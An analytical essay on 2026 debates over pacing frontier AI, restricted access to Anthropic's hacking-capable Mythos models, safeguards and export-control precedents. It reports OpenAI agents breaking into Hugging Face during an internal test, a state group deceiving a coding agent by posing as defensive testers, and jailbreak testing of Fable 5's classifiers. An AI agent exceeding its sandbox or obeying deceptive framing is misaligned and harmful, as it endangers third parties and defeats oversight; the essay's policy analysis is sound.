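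3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Its published risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei conceded in the essay that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", a line that Ball (2026) singled out in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*. An evaluator inside the company could see what the reports omit.

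### Five principles for a law

On 30 November Amodei turned the plan into an outline for legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out its five principles:

1. **Risk assessment.** A company would assess the risks of a frontier model whenever it began to train one or use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine frontier models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other areas of national security. The government could block a release, internal use or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk.
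3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to admit them.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A company might, for example, have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve future ones.
5. **Pacing.** The law would moderate the rate at which abilities advance across the industry.

For the fifth principle, Amodei suggested in September either capping the computing power that companies use for research into new capabilities or blocking any model that passes a capability threshold without safety and security to match. According to *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026), Amodei now prefers the second method because it rewards companies for making their models safer.

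Anthropic has adopted a small version of the speed limit. After it trains a model, it waits 14 days before using that model for research that would improve later ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow. In its June report, Anthropic cited METR measurements suggesting that the length of task a model can complete was doubling about every four months. At that rate, the wait delays progress by at most about a ninth of a doubling for each new model, and probably less, since researchers can keep using the previous one. Anthropic also moved the start of its next training run from November to January to improve its security and alignment work. This longer delay was also voluntary, and Anthropic could shorten the next one.

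The 14-day wait restricts only AI research, so staff could still spend it searching other people's programs for vulnerabilities. The first two principles would cover that work. Under them, Anthropic would have had to assess Mythos Preview before its researchers spent several weeks using it to find flaws, and the government could have stepped in before the public knew the model existed.

### How pacing differs from a halt

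In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop development if it no longer believed AI could be built safely.

This is hard to reconcile with the June report, in which Anthropic expected to pause if its rivals verifiably did, and with Amodei's own wish to let the government block training runs. He seems to accept holding back a model until it meets a standard, but to reject stopping the whole field. Parekh describes the testing and pacing principles together as close to a licence to train. If no company could meet the safety standard for its next model, Amodei's rule would stop frontier training as completely as the pause Hendrycks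 wants.

The remaining disagreement is largely about who bears the burden of proof. Under Amodei's principles, a company may train a model unless the government finds an unacceptable risk. Advocates of a halt want companies to stop until someone shows that the next model is safe. When the evidence is poor, as it is for models that don't exist yet, the first rule allows training and the second prevents it.

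### Moore's appeal and the problem of hacking

Most of the case for pacing does not depend on models being able to find software flaws. The letter does not mention hacking. Favaro and Clark bring up vulnerabilities mainly to show that today's models would change the world even if progress stopped. They write that Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in the first weeks of Project Glasswing, and that the bottleneck in defence moved from finding flaws to patching them. In Amodei's botnet scenario, the swarm does its damage by hacking, but it is dangerous because it attacks without being told to.

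Richard Moore, a former head of Britain's foreign intelligence service MI6, wants AI development held back while governments and businesses deal with models that can hack, such as Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to *Former MI6 chief urges AI slowdown*, a report on his remarks at an event for risk managers. He expects OpenAI and Chinese developers to have similar models, and wants to slow development "just enough". His successor, Blaise Metreweli, has warned of broad cyber disruption and called for a global agreement, according to CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement* (2026).

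Hospitals and banks would deal with such models largely by installing patches and replacing equipment that can no longer be patched. That gives Moore's slowdown a more definite purpose than a slowdown to wait for progress in alignment. Inspectors could count how many critical systems still had known flaws, but there is no agreed measure of how aligned a model is.

Like a halt, though, a slowdown would not shorten the existing backlog of unpatched flaws. It would only keep a stronger model from adding harder flaws while maintainers work through the backlog, and that would require the other developers Moore mentions to slow down too.

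Pachocki draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same danger. The strongest argument he sees for training much smarter models quickly is that defenders need them. He also writes that there is a narrow window in which to secure critical systems with the best models available now, and Moore could agree. They disagree about whether defenders need the next model as well. If patching is the bottleneck, a model that only finds more flaws will help defenders little, but one that writes reliable patches, or helps operators install them without breaking anything, could help a great deal.

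### Companies policing themselves

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026), a scholar of political communication, thinks Amodei is sincere but objects that his plan asks the public to trust the AI industry to regulate itself. Amodei cites bank supervisors, some of whom work inside the banks they oversee. Karpf replies that these supervisors are there only because the government requires it, and that they can do their job because banks face heavy fines for not complying.

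He also asks who would pay the embedded evaluators. If they earn as much as Anthropic's engineers, the money will probably come from funders with a stake in the company. If they earn a fifth as much for similar work, they will eventually apply for jobs there. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's audits of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal. He cites the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR has too few staff to check Anthropic and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has.

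The criticism was partly unfair even in September, since Amodei's essay called on governments to require other frontier companies to admit evaluators too. By November he had moved closer to Karpf. He wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution," because a single company that defects can endanger the public. A law like the one he outlines would give evaluators the government backing that Karpf says they need, but it would still have to settle who employs and pays them.

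Karpf's objection applies better to OpenAI. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman published an essay on the same day as Amodei's second one. It proposed shared limits on AI capability that would rise only as companies proved their safeguards, but Parekh notes that it included no government role and no means of enforcement.

### The charge of commercial motive

Critics in the White House and the industry said in June that Anthropic was using safety as an excuse to slow its rivals. In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (2026), the blogger Rod Trent calls pacing a "moat", a barrier against competition. Karpf points out that when Amodei proposed slowing the race, Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. He concludes that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public". Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, eleven days before the second essay (BNN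 Bloomberg, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026).

Rivals' staff signed the letter in large numbers, and Trent says Altman, Musk and Hassabis welcomed the September essay. Both would be unlikely if the aim were only to hold back rivals. But they don't rule out a different version of the charge, that all the established companies could gain from rules that they can afford and newcomers can't.

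Some evidence suggests that Anthropic's drafting served its interests. An Anthropic draft bill that leaked in the autumn would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, doubted it was better than no bill. He is otherwise sympathetic to the company and had endorsed the letter. In November, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mostly set a minimum that states could exceed, which addresses much of that complaint.

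The AI researcher Jeremy Howard proposed a test of sincerity for labs that call for a slowdown, which Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog in June. Under the test, the lab with the best model should stop using it for frontier research and give everyone else access to it. Howard doesn't favour a slowdown himself, but he thinks a company that asks for one should start by giving up its own advantage. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a very weak form of the first requirement. The second would defeat the purpose of a slowdown, because the frontier would advance as soon as another lab used the model to build a better one, although Howard says that by definition it would not. And if the best model can break into computers, giving it to everyone also gives it to criminals.

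None of this is evidence for or against the claim that AI is accelerating. METR's estimate supports Amodei's view that it is, though readers who share Gyges's doubts about METR will give it less weight. Anthropic's commercial motive is a good reason to have someone else write the rules, but it doesn't show that rules are unnecessary.

### Whether the letter understates the danger

Nate Soares of MIRI criticised the Pacing the Frontier letter as too weak. The signatories wrote that AI could create a much better future but that "that outcome is not guaranteed". Soares replied that experts put the chance of AI destroying civilisation at anywhere from 2% to over 90%, and that engineers who disagreed that much about whether a bridge was safe would close it. He thought the letter's phrase "address emerging risks" could refer to anything from today's break-ins to the replacement of humanity. He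 also thought security measures and oversight would be futile against a system that was rapidly improving itself. He wanted the signatories to say that society may need the option to stop before automated research accelerates out of control.

Mowshowitz, who reproduces the criticism, agrees with much of it but defends the wording. He argues that people who disagree about how likely a catastrophe is can still agree to prepare for one, and that many signatories would not have signed a statement that said "stop". He sees the security measures as necessary but not intended to be sufficient. Soares himself called the statement progress.

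Mowshowitz seems right about a request to build tools, because a government can start work on inspecting data centres without settling the probability of extinction. But the vagueness meant that the companies that endorsed the letter did not agree on any trigger, so each remains free to say that the time to slow down has not come.

### Antitrust law

US antitrust law might prevent companies from agreeing to slow down together. It restricts agreements between competitors that limit competition, and a pact to delay better products could well count as one. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the letter, listed antitrust among the difficulties of coordinating a slowdown. Amodei concedes that some of the coordination he wants is "legally challenging".

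An exemption from antitrust law would remove the obstacle, but it would also let the largest AI companies make agreements that suit them. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse" and describes how companies could hold safety talks until Washington takes the lead.

A law that bound each company separately would avoid most of the problem, because the companies would not need a pact. Amodei took this route in November, and it depends on Congress and the president. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton he expects Democrats to try to regulate AI and the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass.

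## The case for limiting access while development continues

A developer can restrict who uses its model without a treaty or act of Congress, as Anthropic did on its own in April. Attackers and defenders search for the same flaws, so if defenders get a new model some months before anyone else, they can repair flaws that attackers would otherwise have used. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes this head start as "a window of time" before similar models become generally available or reach malicious users.

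On this argument, the danger comes from attackers getting the model, so it is enough to keep it from them while defenders use the time to repair software. Stopping training is unnecessary and would also delay better repair tools.

### Who got Mythos Preview

Project Glasswing's 12 launch partners were Anthropic itself, Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon's cloud business, the chip makers Nvidia and Broadcom, the network equipment maker Cisco, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the nonprofit Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to over 40 unnamed organisations that build or maintain critical software. Mosk notes that all the launch partners have their headquarters in the United States and are among the largest makers of the operating systems, browsers, cloud services and network equipment that other firms depend on. Choosing such companies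 is sensible because if Microsoft, for example, repairs a flaw in Windows, everyone who installs the update benefits.

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), partners could use the model for defensive work on their own systems and on open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Anthropic expected them to look for flaws in source code and in finished programs whose source code they couldn't see, and to run penetration tests, which are authorised attacks meant to show how a real intruder would get in.

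Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model. Its thousand-run search of OpenBSD had cost under $20,000, so the full amount would pay for at least 5,000 searches of that size. It also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. In August, when patching had become the bottleneck, it added a $35 million fund for securing open-source projects. This fund was also in credits, which can pay for AI-written patches but not for the time volunteer maintainers spend reviewing them.

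On 2 June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it chose them because a successful attack on the code of any one of them could be catastrophic, and in most cases could affect more than 100 million people. Each also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

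In the same announcement, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced cyber tools. Glasswing then had about 200 members, and Anthropic could not reach the rest by picking members one at a time.

### The same model in two versions

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released a model in separate Fable and Mythos forms for the first time, making Fable 5 available to everyone and Mythos 5 to Glasswing members. Fable 5's safeguards are classifiers, separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse. When a classifier flags a cybersecurity request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead, and the user sees a notice. Mythos 5 answers these requests itself. Anthropic reported that Fable 5's classifiers, which also cover biology and chemistry, flagged requests in fewer than 5% of sessions.

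A week earlier, Anthropic had written that it did not have safeguards good enough for such a release and that, as far as it knew, no other developer did either. It said the challenge was to make them both strong and precise. Fable 5's safeguards were not precise, because Anthropic tuned them to be overly broad and accepted that they would sometimes block harmless requests.

There is fairly good evidence that the safeguards were strong. Outsiders spent over 1,000 hours in a bug bounty, which pays people for finding flaws, without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that gets round the safeguards on almost any request. However, AISI made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks it probably can't prevent universal jailbreaks completely, so it aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them widely. It keeps records of all traffic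 to these models for 30 days, partly to help it do this.

The imprecision hurts defenders without approval. Anthropic's Dianne Penn acknowledged that some legitimate security work would go to the weaker model, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

In August Anthropic found a way to serve some of these defenders without giving them direct access to the model. Business customers can have Mythos 5 scan code they own and receive a list of flaws with suggested patches, but they can't type instructions to it, so they can't ask it for an exploit. This removes much of the risk, but readers can still learn from a detailed report where a flaw is, and requiring ownership is a weak safeguard for open-source code, which anyone can copy.

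### Checking the user

A week after Glasswing's launch, OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model variant that is more permissive with vetted users. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them. OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams to its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, after identity checks. It later extended the programme to GPT-5.5. Approved defenders get fewer refusals on authorised security work, but OpenAI still restricts requests that could enable real-world harm.

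A model often can't tell an attacker from a defender by the request alone. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state deceived the company's coding agent in 2025 by presenting the group's work as defensive security testing. The agent carried out an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work in a campaign against about 30 organisations, and the group broke into a few of them. An identity check would have made this deception harder, although a state can set up a plausible front company.

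Anthropic moved closer to OpenAI's approach in October, when its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three tiers of access to its strongest models. Glasswing's members moved into the highest tier. The table summarises the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| Tier | Who can apply | Main work allowed | Users per organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether reported flaws are real | No default limit |
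| Red Team Access | Organisations only | Authorised penetration tests, building exploits | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Organisations only | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Up to 25 |

Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days and Red Team Access applications within two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team decisions. Specialized Access has no target decision time because Anthropic reviews each applicant in depth with the US government.

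### The British case for a defender's advantage

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) believes defenders can stay ahead if they adopt AI early. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* introduces a joint post with the NCSC on using AI to make systems harder to break into, detect and investigate threats, and automate the response to an attack. The last two uses rely on control of the network where the attack takes place, which only the defender has, rather than on finding flaws first.

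There was some evidence for this in the spring. The NCSC reported in March that the best public models could complete more than half of a simulated attack on a company, at about £65 an attempt. Eighteen months earlier, the best models had made almost no progress on it. But the attacks tended to be fairly easy to detect, as Woodward and Rogoyski point out, so a company that monitored its network had a good chance of noticing one. It is unclear whether this is still true of the autumn 2026 models, because AISI tested them with no security team watching.

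Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, said government teams were using AI to find vulnerabilities that would otherwise have taken weeks or months to find, according to Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead”*. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, expects the ability to find flaws in code to be good for security in the end. The Record reports that he also warned that AI would increasingly expose organisations that had neglected their defences.

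According to TechRadar, Horne says tools like Mythos Preview are a net benefit only if somebody secures them. This part of his view supports restricting access. But the NCSC is mostly telling organisations to use AI and get the basics right, and a head start is of little use to an organisation that does neither.

### Who gets to choose

Ten days after the launch, Yoshua Bengio objected that "private individuals are deciding the fate of infrastructure for everyone else". He asked what would happen to the companies and countries without access. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Mythos cybersecurity capabilities require urgent international cooperation* that Bengio wants a regulator for advanced AI, similar to the US Food and Drug Administration, and an international agreement that includes China.

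Anthropic's defenders can reply that no such regulator existed in April. The company could give the model to a chosen few, to everyone or to nobody, and giving it to everyone would have put Bengio's excluded countries in more danger. This argument is good for an emergency, but it gets weaker the longer the arrangement lasts. Anthropic itself suggested at the launch that an independent body might be the right one to run such work in the medium term. Six months later the US government was helping to vet the highest tier, but Anthropic still ran the programme and reserved the right to withdraw access "in our sole discretion" from users who broke its rules.

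The power to choose who gets access also has commercial value. Axios reported in June that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. Early access could help security firms such as CrowdStrike win customers from competitors. Goldstein remarks that the launch group conspicuously excluded OpenAI, though that mattered less once GPT-5.5 had nearly caught up.

Bengio's objection is about who restricts access, and a public regulator would have to restrict it too. The regulator would need to decide who gets access first, and Anthropic's June criterion, the number of people an attack could harm, would be a reasonable place to start.

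### Countries, small firms and researchers left outside

Goldstein called Glasswing responsible and necessary but expected it to reach only a tiny share of the world's vulnerable infrastructure at first, with US interests protected before others. As he expected, access outside the US was limited in the first weeks. The Bank of England had to press Anthropic for access on behalf of British banks, and regulators elsewhere in Europe said they had none. Ireland's NCSC noted in its *statement on Anthropic’s Mythos Preview model* that the model was unavailable for independent testing.

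The June expansion helped some of them. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* reproduces a list of 14 countries, all friendly to the United States and none in Africa or Latin America. Anthropic's terms bar Chinese and Russian companies, under rules older than the model. Mosk compares this to an export control, because a private company's rules divide access to a strategic technology along geopolitical lines. The exclusion also affects people outside China. Lenovo, for example, sells computers around the world, and its customers everywhere are worse off if it finds fewer of its own flaws.

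Most outsiders benefit indirectly, since they run software made by Glasswing members and can install the patches. That is the best reply to this objection, and it is nearly a complete one for an office that uses ordinary laptops and a cloud service. But those patches don't fix a program that a hospital or tax authority wrote for itself, or a well-made product that somebody has set up badly.

Access can also end suddenly. In June a US export-control order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer, including government users in allied countries. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that access to frontier models is a privilege that the producing state can withdraw within days. They doubt that most countries could build their own, because the cost of the leading models rises by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year and two countries control about 90% of the computing power. They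 recommend that other countries negotiate guaranteed access, run models on domestic computers, share resources with their neighbours and keep open-weight models as a fallback.

Basic security failures still account for most successful intrusions, and attackers who use AI have so far mostly exploited unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services. A country that lost access to these AI systems tomorrow could still fix those weaknesses, but its dependence would become more serious as attackers' models improved.

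Independent researchers complained instead about competing with company teams that had Mythos Preview. Companies pay outsiders who report flaws in their products, and Mosk counts about 7,200 people and teams credited with at least one in 2024. None of them received Mythos Preview, so many turned to other firms' software. Since October, individuals with a passport or similar document have been able to apply for Defense Access, but only organisations can get permission to build exploits, which independent researchers may need to prove that a flaw matters.

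### What happens before release

An access list restricts customers but has no effect on what a model does inside the company that made it. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were running in an internal test with reduced safeguards, in an environment the company believed was isolated. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the break-in on faulty isolation and on instructions whose limits nobody had reliably enforced. They argue that regulators pay too much attention to the terms of a model's release and too little to how companies deploy and contain it.

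A supporter of restricted access can accept this and ask for better isolation, which doesn't require slower training. That seems right for accidents in testing, but it doesn't address the worry about recursive self-improvement, which can happen without outside customers.

### When limited access would be enough

Restricting access is enough without a slowdown only if the head start lasts longer than the repairs take. Under Anthropic's 135-day limit, the details of a flaw reported on launch day could have stayed private until 20 August. In June the company expected many other developers to have comparable models, possibly without safeguards, in 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. That is enough time to fix a browser that updates itself, but probably not a water plant that goes years between updates. Repairs have been slow so far. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms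 Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found that only 217 of the 37,966 findings Anthropic had reported were marked as fixed.

The safeguards on public versions would also have to work, and the vetting would have to keep out attackers who pose as defenders. Other developers would need to be equally careful, since criminals need only one comparable model without safeguards.

Defenders would have to deal with a new batch of software flaws each time a more capable model arrived. If the next model finds harder flaws before they have dealt with the last batch, its developer can release it anyway or lengthen the delay. Restricting access for longer without slowing training would reduce the danger from criminals, but it would increase the danger inside the companies, because they would hold models further and further ahead of anything the public has seen.

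Limiting access is enough only if misuse by outsiders is the main danger and defenders can keep up. Anthropic does not think defenders have kept up so far. On 8 October, when it announced a further programme for critical infrastructure and open-source software, Anthropic (2026) wrote that Glasswing's partners had found many vulnerabilities but that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". Its chief executive had called for slower development less than a month earlier.

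## The case against brakes

Opponents of brakes also cite Glasswing's slow repairs. They argue that if defenders can't keep up, governments should put their effort into repairing software, because holding back a model doesn't repair any of it.

### Flaws that were already there

Anthropic's model Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, and Mozilla used the model to find 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser. If a halt in 2025 had kept Anthropic from training the model, these flaws would have remained for anyone else skilled enough to find them. In *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?*, the security researcher Bruce Schneier (2026) expects attackers to use such models to break into critical systems, but he also expects defenders to use them for repairs, and he cites Mozilla as an example.

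The best reply is that attackers can't use a flaw until someone finds it, and these models greatly reduce the skill needed to find one. In *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*, Schneier and Raghavan (2026) think defence will probably win eventually, but that there may be "a few years of constant hacks" first. They are most hopeful about phones, browsers and large internet services, which are easy to patch, and less hopeful about cars, electrical transformers and old banking and airline systems. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that Anthropic, in a draft blog post it leaked by accident, also warned of coming models that could exploit flaws "in ways that far outpace the efforts of defenders".

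Even well-meant reports can do harm if they arrive too fast. Suppose the volunteers who maintain a program receive 50 valid reports a week and can repair 10 flaws a week, in the order they were reported. By week 25 they have repaired the 250 flaws reported in the first five weeks. The flaws from week 6 are still unrepaired when Anthropic's 135-day limit runs out, and attackers may soon be able to read the details. This is a good reason to pay maintainers, send a working patch with each report, or report more slowly, but a weaker reason to stop training, since Mythos Preview already finds more flaws than maintainers can handle.

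### Whether existing tools could have done the same

Some people doubted that Mythos Preview had changed much. *Cybersecurity after Mythos*, from the newsletter mtslive, compared the model's exclusivity to that of a luxury handbag, but added that evidence for the model's abilities had accumulated since the launch. Older AI models had already found serious flaws. *Examining the Mythos*, an article from The Economist, reports that a January update to OpenSSL, which helps secure connections between websites, fixed a dozen flaws that one firm's AI models had found. In March Anthropic announced that an earlier version of Claude had found almost a fifth of the high-severity bugs that Firefox's developers fixed in 2025.

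In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that automatic tools have been "superhuman" at finding vulnerabilities for years. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs until one makes it crash. A symbolic execution engine works out which inputs would send a program down each path through its code. Anyone could download these tools, yet they came to be used mainly for defense, partly because defenders had deeper access to the systems they were testing.

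The later tests support the sceptics on finding flaws but not on exploiting them. A fuzzer can make a browser crash, but turning that crash into an attack used to take an expert. Mythos Preview improved most at building such attacks. The evidence for this no longer comes only from Anthropic, since the model also led CAISI's exploit-building test by a wide margin.

The narrower claim, that Mythos Preview was not unique, was true within a month. This is a good objection to restricting one company's model while leaving its rivals alone. But it is not reassuring, because an ability is harder to keep from criminals when several developers have it.

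### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor also give the most developed account of what to do instead of braking. It appears in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published a year before Mythos Preview. They argue that a model often lacks the information that would show a request is harmful. A persuasive email, for example, could be for marketing or the start of a fraud. They therefore want to rely mainly on defences where attacks arrive, such as email filters, browsers that block malicious sites, and operating systems that prevent unauthorised access. These also work against human attackers, and they keep working when someone obtains a model without safeguards.

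They call this resilience, the capacity of a system to withstand and adapt to harm. They cite the early internet as a precedent. Worms, programs that spread by themselves between machines, did billions of dollars of damage, and 15-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites. People responded by paying for reports of flaws, building better browsers and operating systems, and patching more reliably, while access to computers stayed open.

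The May essay by Narayanan and Kapoor responds to the writer Derek Thompson, who thinks AI may justify extraordinary regulation because, unlike earlier technologies, it gains dangerous abilities that even its developers did not foresee. Narayanan and Kapoor call a government intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts before any harm has occurred, restricts people who are not responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. By their test, a training halt passed by Congress would be extraordinary in the first two respects, and the June export-control order against Anthropic was extraordinary in all three.

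Their deeper objection is that restriction is brittle. Controls on nuclear weapons work to some extent because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. They see no such physical bottleneck for AI, so a government would have to keep adding restrictions, first on open-weight models and then perhaps on ordinary paid access. If a technical breakthrough made training much cheaper, the restrictions could all fail at once, leaving a society that had relied on them with few other defences. They underrate the chip bottleneck, because the largest training runs still need thousands of chips in one place. Their objection is much stronger against attempts to contain an ability that smaller models already have.

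Narayanan and Kapoor suggest spending money that would otherwise go into enforcement on simulated AI attacks against schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses, so that those organisations can find their own weaknesses. They also want rewards for reporting flaws to extend beyond tech companies' products. They call Project Glasswing important but insufficient.

The practical difficulty is that many institutions have to act, whereas a brake needs only a few companies to comply. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that Congress would have to provide money, agencies would have to cooperate, and warnings would have to reach thousands of local organisations quickly. They describe the US government's record on such work as underwhelming. Until this work is funded, keeping the strongest models away from attackers may be a small hospital's only defence.

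They do accept that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare, and that restricting access might help in the short run. In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan wrote in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that slowing change "can buy valuable time", but warned against preserving the status quo for its own sake. Their argument is therefore strongest against relying on restriction, and much weaker against a short delay that defenders use well.

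It also depends on their view of AI that acts against its users' wishes. They consider catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the risks they discuss, and expect defences against hackers to help against misaligned systems too. Better security at Hugging Face would have helped in July, whether the intruders were people or OpenAI's agents. But Narayanan and Kapoor concede that some of their proposals, such as encouraging open-weight models, could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They advise governments to pursue these cautiously and be ready to change course.

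### The open-weights letter and Anthropic's reply

On 24 July 2026, 25 companies and organisations published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter opposing restrictions on open-weight models. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, wrote that Microsoft had organised the letter and interpreted it as an attempt to prevent a government ban. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, although both sell mostly closed models. By Microsoft's count, more than 270 organisations eventually signed.

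Most of the letter is about lower costs, competition and freedom from a single supplier. On security, the signatories argued that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. They added that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, because thieves can breach them and outsiders may not see when they go wrong. They admitted that developers lose control of a model once people download it, and that modified copies are hard to trace.

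The first argument shows that defenders need access, not that everyone does. Microsoft, Nvidia, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation all signed on the first day, but they already had Mythos Preview as Glasswing partners. Open weights matter more to organisations that haven't been given such access. A hospital that runs a downloaded model can keep using it whatever Washington or Anthropic decides, but so can a criminal.

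The signatories also compared open models to open-source software, in which outsiders can find mistakes and fix them. The comparison is only partly right. A programmer can find a mistake by reading the code and send everyone a correction, but nobody can read a model's weights that way, so outsiders have to learn about its faults mostly by testing it. Even if they build better safeguards, anyone with an old copy can keep using it without them.

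Anthropic did not sign the letter. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, accused the company of trying to "kneecap open source", according to The Next Web. Three days after the letter, Amodei replied in Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models* (2026) that the company had never advocated a ban. He wrote that banning American businesses from using Chinese open models would protect Anthropic from competition but do nothing about criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

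Amodei called for three other measures. He wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, and to stop companies from using the outputs of American models on an industrial scale to train their own. He also wants mandatory pre-release tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks. He concedes that the tests would have to be global to work, and so would need China's agreement.

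He disputes the letter's claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers, and thinks the opposite is at least as likely. His example is biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. That is a serious reason for caution about biology, but it has little bearing on software, where a maintainer can sometimes release a patch within days. A Just Security analysis of Mythos Preview also distinguishes the two risks, because people can use vulnerability discovery for patching almost as readily as for hacking.

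Amodei wants tests to settle such questions. Tests could show that a model writes working exploits, but not whether hospitals will install the patches, which affects who benefits just as much.

### A precedent from export controls

Governments had already tried to control hacking tools, and their first attempt nearly restricted the people who repair software. The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among about 40 countries to license exports of weapons and of civilian goods with military uses. After the Arab Spring, campaigners showed that repressive governments had used Western surveillance software to spy on dissidents, as Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* recounts. In 2013 the members added tools for "intrusion software" to their export control list. They were targeting spyware sellers such as FinFisher and Hacking Team, according to SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity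 Industry Remains Concerned Over Wassenaar Arrangement*.

The definition of intrusion software covered software designed to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protections. The software also had to take or change data, or alter how a program runs so that the program carries out instructions from outside. The members controlled the systems for generating, operating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not intrusion software itself.

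That wording covers spyware, but the second part also describes an ordinary exploit, including the demonstration a researcher sends to prove a flaw is real. Derasat's *Why an Arms Control Pact Has Security Experts Up in Arms* notes that the controls would have applied to some tools for authorised penetration tests. A researcher in Boston who explained to a maintainer in Berlin how to exploit a flaw, so that the maintainer could fix it, might have been exporting controlled technology and might have needed a licence first. Just Security had asked early on whether controls meant for finished attack code would also restrict knowledge of a vulnerability. Companies also worried that the controls might cover antivirus programs that update themselves.

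In 2015 the US Commerce Department proposed rules to implement the controls. It published 32 answers to common questions to calm the industry, but these provoked more objections, according to Covington's *Cyber surveillance* (2018). Within months it promised to start again, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2015) reported. In 2016 the commerce secretary, Penny Pritzker, told the industry that the United States would not implement the controls and would ask the other members to delete them.

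The members kept the controls but narrowed them in December 2017. People no longer needed an export licence to share technical information across borders when disclosing a vulnerability or responding to an attack. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who took part in the talks, explained the change in a commentary quoted in The Register's *Infosec controls relaxed a little after latest Wassenaar meeting* (2017). The United States adopted its own version in 2021, with an exception for much ordinary security work.

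Some of this applies to AI. A rule that defines a tool by what it can do will also restrict defenders, because they need tools with the same capabilities as attackers' tools. The hacking trait in the Sanders–Casar bill has this problem. Rules based on the activity work better. Anthropic's tiers of access resemble the 2017 exemptions in allowing incident response more freely than attacks. Fixed performance limits also become outdated. At the same 2017 meeting, the members relaxed controls on computers partly because newer machines kept exceeding the limits, and PauseAI's threshold of 10^25 operations could become outdated for the same reason.

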